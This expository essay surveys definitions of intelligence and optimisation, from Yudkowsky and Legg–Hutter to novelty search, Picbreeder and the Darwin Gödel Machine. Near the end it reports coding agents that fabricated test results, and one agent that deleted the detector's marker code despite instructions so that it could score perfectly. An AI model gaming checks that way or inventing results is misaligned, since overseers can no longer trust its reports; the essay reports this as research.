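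Yudkowsky and Soares hold that predictions have one best scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has an 80% chance. If the score were the probability given to the actual weather, an honest forecast would earn 0.68 on average and a false claim of certainty would earn 0.8. With base-2 logarithms, the honest forecast averages −0.72, a forecast of 90% averages −0.79, and a forecast of 100% risks an infinite penalty. Logarithmic scores also add up, so the total is the same whether the forecaster treats rain and wind as one question or two.

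Steering has no such standard, because success depends on what the system is trying to achieve. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled at pursuing opposite outcomes. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone with consistent preferences among gambles acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, but the theorem does not determine which one. Systems that steer well may therefore pursue different goals, even though good predictors tend to converge on the same predictions. Prediction and steering also overlap, since a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments.

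This definition is broader than the 2008 one but less exact. It doesn't quantify steering, and it leaves out efficiency. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, explains that the book uses the word for capabilities rather than the processes behind them, because a very capable machine would have the same effects whatever people called it. That is a sound reason to use the word this way in a book about danger, but it doesn't show that the capabilities have a common explanation.

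Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Like Chollet, they would judge a system's generality by how much it can learn instead of by how much it knows. For example, a driver who memorises the routes to work and the shops may be quicker on those routes, but one who has learned the map can go anywhere in town. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and reaches a similar pair of abilities, predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

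### Universal intelligence

There had already been an attempt to put breadth into a formula. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They write it as a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Term | Meaning |
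|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards |
| μ | An environment: a rule giving the probability of each next observation and reward |
| E | All environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| C(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
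| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

(Legg and Hutter write K for complexity, which has nothing to do with search efficiency.)

The environment supplies the goal, because it determines what earns a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

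The factor 2^(−C(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with 20 bits. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the heavily weighted environments.

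Deep Blue has a very low score because it can only play chess. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to the score. An agent that only records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because that strategy brings reward in many simple environments.

The formula also gives higher scores to agents that look ahead. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and gets 16 times the reward it would get for resting at that step. All rewards halve with each step, so climbing and sliding gives about five times as much total reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, like the population at 100, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

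Because V is an expected reward, universal intelligence is less sensitive to luck than the optimisation power of a single outcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might answer "No" and survive, which is a better outcome even though "Yes" was the more intelligent choice.

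### Why nobody can calculate it

Universal intelligence is not computable, because no program can always find the length of the shortest program for a given task. It would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and fit with the evidence so far, considers every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It isn't computable either. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating an agent's score by testing it on randomly generated programs, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

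A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one. But ten extra bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and Legg and Hutter accept that this can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expect little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, and say that no elegant solution exists. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, the weights would have to come from some other principle, and the ranking of agents would depend on that choice too.

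### What constraints add

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence. If all real agents have limited resources, the definition doesn't need to include them. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a goal for engineers rather than part of the definition.

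The rat is a good objection to dividing by resources, but a weaker one to the idea that the best way to think depends on the resources available. AIXI is no guide to how a chess program should use one second per move. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best program its machine can run, judged by expected utility in its environment. With one second per move, that program will sometimes play bad moves, but it is optimal because no other program would do better on the same machine in the same time.

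Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed with colleagues, applies this idea to people. It treats a habit of thought as possibly the best use of limited time and attention. Someone who has to guess the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C and adjust downwards. The guess usually stays too close to 100, but stopping early is reasonable if the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra time and attention. Critics can reply that a researcher who is free to assume how much time and attention thinking takes can make almost any error look rational, so the analysis needs independent evidence of those amounts.

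In 2013 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun put a price on choosing itself. Their agent starts with a default distribution q, which gives the probability of each outcome if it makes no effort. It chooses a new distribution p to maximise expected utility minus a cost for departing from the default:

Σ p(x)U(x) − c × Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)]

The second sum measures in bits how far p is from q, and c is the penalty per bit. The optimal p(x) is proportional to q(x) × 2^(U(x)/c). Good outcomes become more likely, and the smaller c is, the more probability the agent puts on the best one.

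Suppose fitness is the utility on the three-gene landscape and all eight genotypes are equally likely by default. A random draw then has an expected fitness of 1.09.

| Cost per bit | Probability of 111 | Expected fitness | Bits used | Fitness minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.5% | 1.21 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 36.9% | 1.37 | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 81.7% | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 1.99 | 2.91 | 1.70 |

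Choosing 111 with certainty takes 3 bits. At a penalty of 0.5 per bit, that subtracts 1.5 and leaves only 0.5, so the agent would do better to draw at random. Simulated annealing produces the same kind of distribution if it runs long enough at a fixed temperature.

The bits in this formula match those of optimisation power. For example, to guarantee an outcome at least as good as 100, the agent can choose at random between 100 and 111, which takes exactly 2 bits. The bits do not measure computing time, so 111 counts as 3 bits however long the agent takes to find it.

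### Effort and the shape of the space

Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Optimization*, objected that exhaustive search is usually the best method by Yudkowsky's measure. On the three-gene landscape, checking all eight genotypes always gives 3 bits, while a greedy walk averages 2.6. The objection is correct, and it is why Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires efficiency. His reply therefore depends on efficiency, which he could not make precise.

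Optimisation power also doesn't measure how hard a target is to find. A reader named Toby, commenting on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, the bits must follow a trivial pattern, such as strict alternation, which only two strings satisfy. In the second, they must form a music file of a pleasant song. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can solve it, and the second scores fewer because there are many pleasant songs.

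Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. For a system that tries random strings and learns only whether each one passes, the alternating bits are harder to find. He suggested that the difference lies in how easy it is to find a program that searches the space well. Another reader pointed out that graded feedback from the tester would make the first task much easier, just as the clicks of the combination lock helped the thief.

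The objection holds for optimisation power itself, and Yudkowsky concedes that some spaces are easier to search than others. His measure doesn't depend on which possibilities are neighbours, so it doesn't help predict whether a search will get stuck. For example, 111 scores 3 bits whether the search began next to it, at 110, or at 000, where an uphill search gets stuck.

### Wealth, passwords and defaults

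In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in any single domain. By that standard, happening to learn the password to a forgotten bank account does not make a person intelligent, because the password may be worth many bits but opens only one account.

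Money is a harder case because it is useful in almost every domain. It can be counted among the resources used, but an observer then has to compare it with time, memory and computing power. Economists make such comparisons using market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that prices set by a human economy cannot be used to measure how intelligent that economy is.

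Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely without the system, which is rarely true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the count with the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the system. The score then depends on the default chosen. A population at 100 scores 2 bits against a random draw from the eight genotypes, but only 1 bit against a random adaptive walk from 000, which ends at 100 half the time and at 010 otherwise. That walk never reaches 111, so 111 would score infinitely many bits against it.

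A commenter on the review illustrated the problem with a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The default has to reflect that difference, and the commenter thought finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. Another objected that an observer who knew exactly how a system worked would never find its results surprising, so nothing would count as optimisation. The reply was that the measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, and knowing that one is present doesn't change that.

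Scores based on rank also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Genotype 100 would still score 2 bits if its fitness were 1.99 instead of 1.2. The review considers measuring each outcome's utility above the worst possible one, then calculating the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one being scored. This gives genotype 100 a score of 0.8 bits. But adding an outcome with a utility of −100 to the list raises the score to 2.0 bits, even if that outcome cannot happen. In another proposal, by John Wentworth, doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits, although the preferences stay the same. The review found no measure that avoided both problems.

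### Whether everything optimises something

These measures assume that the observer knows what the system prefers. Hanson pointed out that any behaviour optimises some preference if the possible preferences are unlimited. After 30 coin flips, an observer can claim that the coin preferred the resulting sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation. Similarly, falling water minimises its height. If everything is an optimiser, defining intelligence as optimisation doesn't distinguish intelligent systems from any others.

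Yudkowsky answers with a compression test. Describing a system's goal and power is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what the system does. Specifying a sequence of flips as the coin's goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. There must also be no simpler description without goals. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to attribute a desire for heads to it, because "it always lands heads" is enough.

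A goal is a useful explanation of a process's results when circumstances vary and the process still reaches the goal. Suppose an observer records where a process ends up on 100 different landscapes of eight genotypes each. Listing the results takes 300 bits. If the process always ends at the fittest genotype, saying so can replace the list for anyone who knows the landscapes. But if all 100 runs were on the same landscape, "it always ends at genotype 111" would do just as well, without mentioning fitness.

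Water fails this test because it collects in the first hollow it reaches, so "it flows downhill" predicts its behaviour better than "it seeks the lowest point". Deep Blue passes for most observers, who can predict that it will win but not how. The test therefore keeps the view from being empty, but it also means that whether something counts as optimisation depends partly on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict human beings as machinery, without referring to their goals.

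### Systems that return to a target

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This test does not depend on surprise. Flint applies it to the whole physical system without first dividing that system into an optimiser and a thing it optimises.

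Flint's first example is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². From x = 1, with a step size of 0.05, the estimate goes to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If someone changes the estimate to 0.5 halfway through, it climbs back towards 1.41. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint's claim that the program can recover from any value is too strong. A small negative value leads to −1.41, which also minimises the function, and at exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there.

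Builders working from a blueprint also form an optimising system with their site, because they replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A tree is an optimising system too, since it grows back after losing a branch. Billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. The definition therefore excludes many systems, which answers the objection that everything optimises something.

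This definition of optimisation includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* calls this the problem of "boring" optimisation, because people usually use the word "optimisation" for something unusual or impressive. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. An engineer can also give the robot a new goal by changing a few places in its memory, while no tiny change will send a rolling ball somewhere else.

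Flint's definition does not require the target to be good. A population on the three-gene landscape climbs back to its peak if a mutation moves it off, so it is an optimising system even when that peak is low. The definition also covers prediction less well than steering. Flint classes a network that recognises faces as an AI system but not an optimising system, because it turns each image into an answer without pushing the world towards any target.

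### Bottle caps, livers and Go players

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan argued against a simpler definition, under which a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps water in the bottle that would otherwise spill out, but it is only a rigid object. Filan acknowledged that the cap is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's compression test, because its shape explains what it does more simply than a goal would.

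He thought his own liver was a better counterexample. The liver is complicated, and without it he would earn no money, but it is not optimising his bank balance. Describing it as if it had that goal might even predict its effects more precisely than the usual description that it removes toxins, makes proteins and helps digestion.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that escapes does not come back. His reply about the liver is less satisfying, because people often need to know which part of a system is responsible. He says that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. But someone who wants to stop a robot from moving a vase has to identify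 the robot, and Flint himself calls the robot the engine of optimisation in that case.

Filan later described a counterexample in the opposite direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo secretly stands ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, but he is still trying to win. He thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer, at least against a weaker opponent.

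Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could check whether a program optimises anything before running it. Tests based on outcomes require someone to run it first, which may be too late if the program is dangerous. In a later review of his bottle-cap post, he wrote that nobody had developed such a definition, as far as he knew.

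## The view that a fixed objective misleads a search

Newell and Simon, Yudkowsky, and Legg and Hutter all judge a system by how well it reaches a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that rewarding progress towards a goal is often a poor way to reach it. When a search stops at a local optimum, they blame the objective function rather than the search method, as programmers usually do, because the objective function determines the landscape's heights and therefore where its dead ends are.

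### Stepping stones

One of their examples is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get free, they must first push their fingers together, which looks like a move away from the goal. An objective function that scored the distance between the fingers would reward pulling. Such an objective is deceptive, meaning that following it uphill leads away from the best solution.

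Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate results that a search needs to reach a solution. Objective-based methods rely on these results looking more and more like the goal. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, argues that often they do not. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephone equipment and later built computers from them. A patron who funded only inventions that resembled a computer would not have funded vacuum tubes.

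A designer who knows the stepping stones to a goal can reward each one in turn, but the more ambitious the goal, the less likely anyone is to know them. Lehman and Stanley also doubt that simulated annealing solves the problem, because it still uses the objective to judge which candidates are better. If dead ends are common enough, a search that escapes one will soon reach another.

This argument shows that objectives can mislead a search, but not how often they do. Even on the three-gene landscape, a greedy walk reaches the global optimum from most starting points. Lehman and Stanley accept that their alternative does not solve every problem, and recommend it mainly for deceptive ones.

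### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It is an evolutionary algorithm with a novelty score in place of fitness, and each round has four steps:

1. Run every candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers, such as the place where a robot stops.
2. Measure the distance from that behaviour to its *k* nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of past behaviours. The average distance is the candidate's novelty.
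3. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Copy and mutate the most novel candidates to make the next population.

The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Suppose robots move along a line, *k* is 3, and earlier robots stopped at 1, 2 and 3 metres. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres from its neighbours, so its novelty is 0.83. One that stops at 8 metres has a novelty of 6 and is much more likely to have offspring. Neither score depends on where the goal is.

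Lehman and Stanley illustrate the difference with a two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. An objective function that rewards distance will at first favour whichever robot falls the farthest, which probably does not lead to walking. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling at first, but once it has found most of them, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Many different genotypes produce the same behaviour, so this search does not have to try everything. For example, a robot's controller can have any number of connections, but the robot can stop in only a limited number of places. Lehman and Stanley also used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

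### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles, four that detected the direction of the goal, and a neural network that turned the readings into movements. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder one, a robot had to go through places much further from the goal before it could reach it.

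The objective-based search scored a robot by how close to the goal it finished, while novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had. A third version selected robots at random. All three used NEAT with the same settings, and each ran 40 times per maze, testing up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Average robots tested (medium) | Hard maze solved |
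|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, the objective was no more useful than random selection. When novelty search succeeded, it needed to test about 35,000 robots on average. It also produced simpler solutions. In the medium maze, its successful networks averaged 25 connections, compared with 67 for the objective-based search.

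However, the objective in this experiment was crude. A score based on distance along the corridors, rather than in a straight line, would not have rewarded the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley could answer that writing such a score requires knowing the route, which the search is supposed to find. That answer is good for a problem nobody has solved, but weaker where designers know enough to improve the objective.

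### What novelty search needs

Novelty search also depends on its designer's knowledge. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that the designer has to choose which features of behaviour to measure, and must know which ones affect success, though not how. In the maze, it was enough to know that location mattered. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward then all depend on the designer's beliefs.

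The effect of the behaviour measure on novelty search depends on which behaviours it treats as the same. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into only 16 squares and recorded just the square where a robot stopped, novelty search took about three times as long but still worked. When they recorded only the distance to the goal, it solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical, so a useful robot may not count as novel if another has stopped in a dead end at the same distance. Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that a measure should group genotypes whose descendants have similar prospects.

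Novelty search also needs a limited space of behaviours. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and the objective-based search in 2. Robots could easily be novel by stopping at a new spot outside, but they learned nothing about the maze by doing so. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), which Stanley co-wrote, acknowledges that the method gets lost in unrestricted domains.

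Critics add that the method weakens as the behaviour space grows. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), it can perform poorly if the space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. But in the walled maze, success did not fall significantly when Lehman and Stanley enlarged the space by recording each robot's position 200 times, which gave 400 numbers per robot. Size seems to matter less than whether the easiest ways to be different are also useful.

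Another objection is that novelty is itself an objective. It is, since the algorithm scores candidates and selects the highest-scoring ones. But a behaviour's score falls as the archive fills with similar ones, so no peak lasts. *Novelty search*, a theoretical paper on the method, finds that the picture of peaks and valleys works for a single generation but not for a whole run. It argues that in the long run the method behaves like drawing behaviours at random with equal probability.

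Drawing behaviours at random is useful because a programmer can choose a network's connections at random but can't directly choose a random behaviour. The walls mattered because random draws find a particular behaviour quickly only if there are few to draw from. The argument against objectives therefore applies only to fixed ones.

### Picbreeder

Stanley's main example of a search without a fixed objective is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got 15 mutated offspring. After some generations the visitor could publish a picture, and others could breed new pictures from it.

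Nearly all such networks draw shapeless blobs, but users found thousands of recognisable pictures, including skulls, butterflies and cars, partly by changing what they were looking for. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who sees an egg mutate into something like a teapot and then pursues the teapot. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the published ancestors of one car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Anyone trying to breed a car from the start would probably have rejected the face.

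Earle and colleagues also report that evolution with a single objective fails even when the target is a known Picbreeder image, but that gradient descent reproduces such images well if the network's layout is fixed in advance. The same objective can therefore mislead one search method but not another, just as a peak can disappear when more moves are available. A defender of Picbreeder can answer that gradient descent had a finished picture to copy, and that the picture existed only because users had found it without aiming for it.

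### The same picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, used this copying to ask whether the way a search reaches a result affects what it finds. They took the network that drew a Picbreeder skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a second network with the same layout by gradient descent, starting from random connection strengths, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

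Because these networks only turn positions into colours, the output of every neuron is also a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The pictures in the trained network were a patchwork that became symmetrical only in the last layer. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

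Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of a cheek, in several separate places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large AI models have the same fault and that it makes them worse at learning and invention. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison between Picbreeder networks and trained copies to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases what a network learned before.

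The comparison does not show that the objective caused the difference. The Picbreeder network grew piece by piece under human selection, while the copy had a fixed layout, a different algorithm and a single target. Kumar and colleagues describe the pictures as a toy domain and do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general. Their evidence about language models is weaker. They report that GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, and they accept that such signs can disappear in larger models.

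### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards behaviours only for being new, whereas quality-diversity methods reward both novelty and quality. The best known of these methods is MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) describes it as a map from a large space of solutions to a smaller space of features, with the best solution kept in each region. The program picks one of the stored solutions, mutates it and works out which region the result belongs to. It stores the result if that region is empty or holds a worse solution.

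Storing candidates by region can carry a search across a valley. Suppose the program divides the three-gene landscape into regions by the number of new gene variants, from zero to three. A search that starts at 000 soon stores 100, which has a fitness of 1.2. A mutation to 110 lowers fitness to 0.8, but the program keeps 110 because it is the first candidate with two new variants. One more mutation gives 111, on the other side of the valley.

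The choice of regions matters here too. With only two regions, one for each variant of the first gene, the search could end up storing 010 in one and 100 in the other. No single mutation of either would then be good enough to store, so the program would never find 111.

Programmers now use language models to propose the mutations. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) had models write programs for *Core War*, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Four different models working together filled 80.6% of the regions, compared with 63.0% for a single model with the same number of calls. The total quality of their stored programs was also more than twice as high. *QD-Rec* (2026) applies the approach to recommendations, and keeps modest ideas because later ones may build on them.

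### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an archive to improve coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

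It starts with one simple agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, gives it a suggestion based on its past failures, and has it edit its own code. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, stays the same.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.1 to an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four such offspring, and 0.27 to one that solves 40% and has none. The program therefore picks the weaker agent almost three times as often.

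After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The second column of scores is for 50 tasks from Polyglot.

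| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it builds on the latest agent even when that agent is bad. An uphill search would never do that, so this version is a poor test of objective-based search. The version that always modifies the best agent is closer to an uphill search, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full method's gain on both tests. Exploring weaker agents added another 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The full method also uses test scores throughout, so its success supports combining an objective with exploration rather than abandoning objectives.

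*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, designed around the mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further improvement. This design applies the stepping-stone argument to agents, since an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a further version in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes, running it five times on each of several tasks. When the task was to design rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the median score rose from 0.06 to 0.37 with an archive and to 0.12 without one. The robot had to raise its body as high as possible, and standing tall was a local optimum, because jumping gets it higher. The new version nearly always found jumping, but an earlier version that people had adapted to the task often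 did not. The earlier version also had an archive, so the archive alone was not enough. The experiments used fixed tests and unchanging language models, and the paper does not claim to have shown unlimited improvement.

### Open-ended search with language models

Researchers call a search open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. To test whether AI could run such a search, Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with models that can interpret images. The models chose parents, published pictures and rated one another's work, with no goal beyond a short description of the system. At first they could choose when to publish, but they published so quickly that the researchers made every session last 20 generations.

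The models found some striking pictures, but Earle and colleagues judged the human collection more varied and its pictures sharper. People also took bigger leaps, while the models reached a car by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, which are mostly parts of cars already. The standard set-up scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 0.612 for choosing at random. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665 but also added vague and noisy images to the collection.

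Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with language models much as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does, with two simple methods. One asks a model for many programs and keeps the best. The other also shows the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six.

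This result gives some support to both sides. The second method does well even though it ignores scores when choosing which programs to build on, so a search can succeed without climbing. But it also lacks ShinkaEvolve's elaborate mechanisms for keeping programs diverse. Restating the problem helped most. On one problem, where lower values are better, every method had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. They call current systems a confined form of open-ended search because people still choose the space.

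### When the score is a proxy

A deceptive objective stops a search from reaching a high score. A search that reaches a high score can still fail, because the score is usually a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose that an hour of ordinary teaching raises both a class's knowledge and its exam marks by 2 points, while an hour of drilling past papers raises marks by 3 points but knowledge by only 0.5. As long as schools only teach, marks measure knowledge perfectly. But a school that has ten hours and aims for the highest marks will spend them all on drilling. Its marks will rise by 30 points and its knowledge by 5, while a school that keeps teaching will gain 20 points in both, so ranking the two by marks will put the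 school whose students learned less first.

Better search makes this problem worse, because methods that help a search escape local optima also help it find ways to raise the score without doing the task. A school that examines every way to raise marks will find drilling, which a less thorough school might never consider.

Novelty can fail in the same way, because Lehman and Stanley introduced it as a proxy for stepping stones. The robots that wandered outside the maze scored high on novelty but were useless as stepping stones. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes a more general version, the "noisy TV" problem, in which a system mistakes random noise for novelty. A screen of static never shows the same picture twice, so a system that seeks only novelty could watch it forever. One proposed remedy is to reward only novelty that an observer can learn from.

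The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of a system gaming its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a test it hadn't run, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues set their system to fix this. Their software inserted markers into the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one, and the agent lost points on a score with a maximum of 2.

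One agent got a perfect score after two rounds of changes by deleting the code that inserted the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. Because the model then had no markers to imitate, the detector found nothing wrong, and the model could go on inventing results. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Another agent removed some of the invented results from its output but scored lower, at 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated.

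## The view that the possibilities cannot be listed in advance

The views described so far all depend on there being a space of possibilities to search, measure or explore. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman denies that living things have such a space. With the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, he argues that nobody can say in advance what organisms might do with the things around them, so neither evolution nor an organism's intelligence is a search. His position is surprising because in the 1980s he devised one of the best-known mathematical models of rugged fitness landscapes.

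### The argument from affordances

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an environment offers to a particular animal. For example, a step affords climbing. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that general intelligence depends on finding and exploiting new affordances. Their everyday example is someone who stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxy rag and some duct tape. The argument has four steps:

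1. Organisms find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or derive one use from another.
3. A search needs a space of possibilities that is defined beforehand.
4. Therefore evolution and the intelligence of organisms are not search, and algorithms, which are confined to defined spaces, cannot match them.

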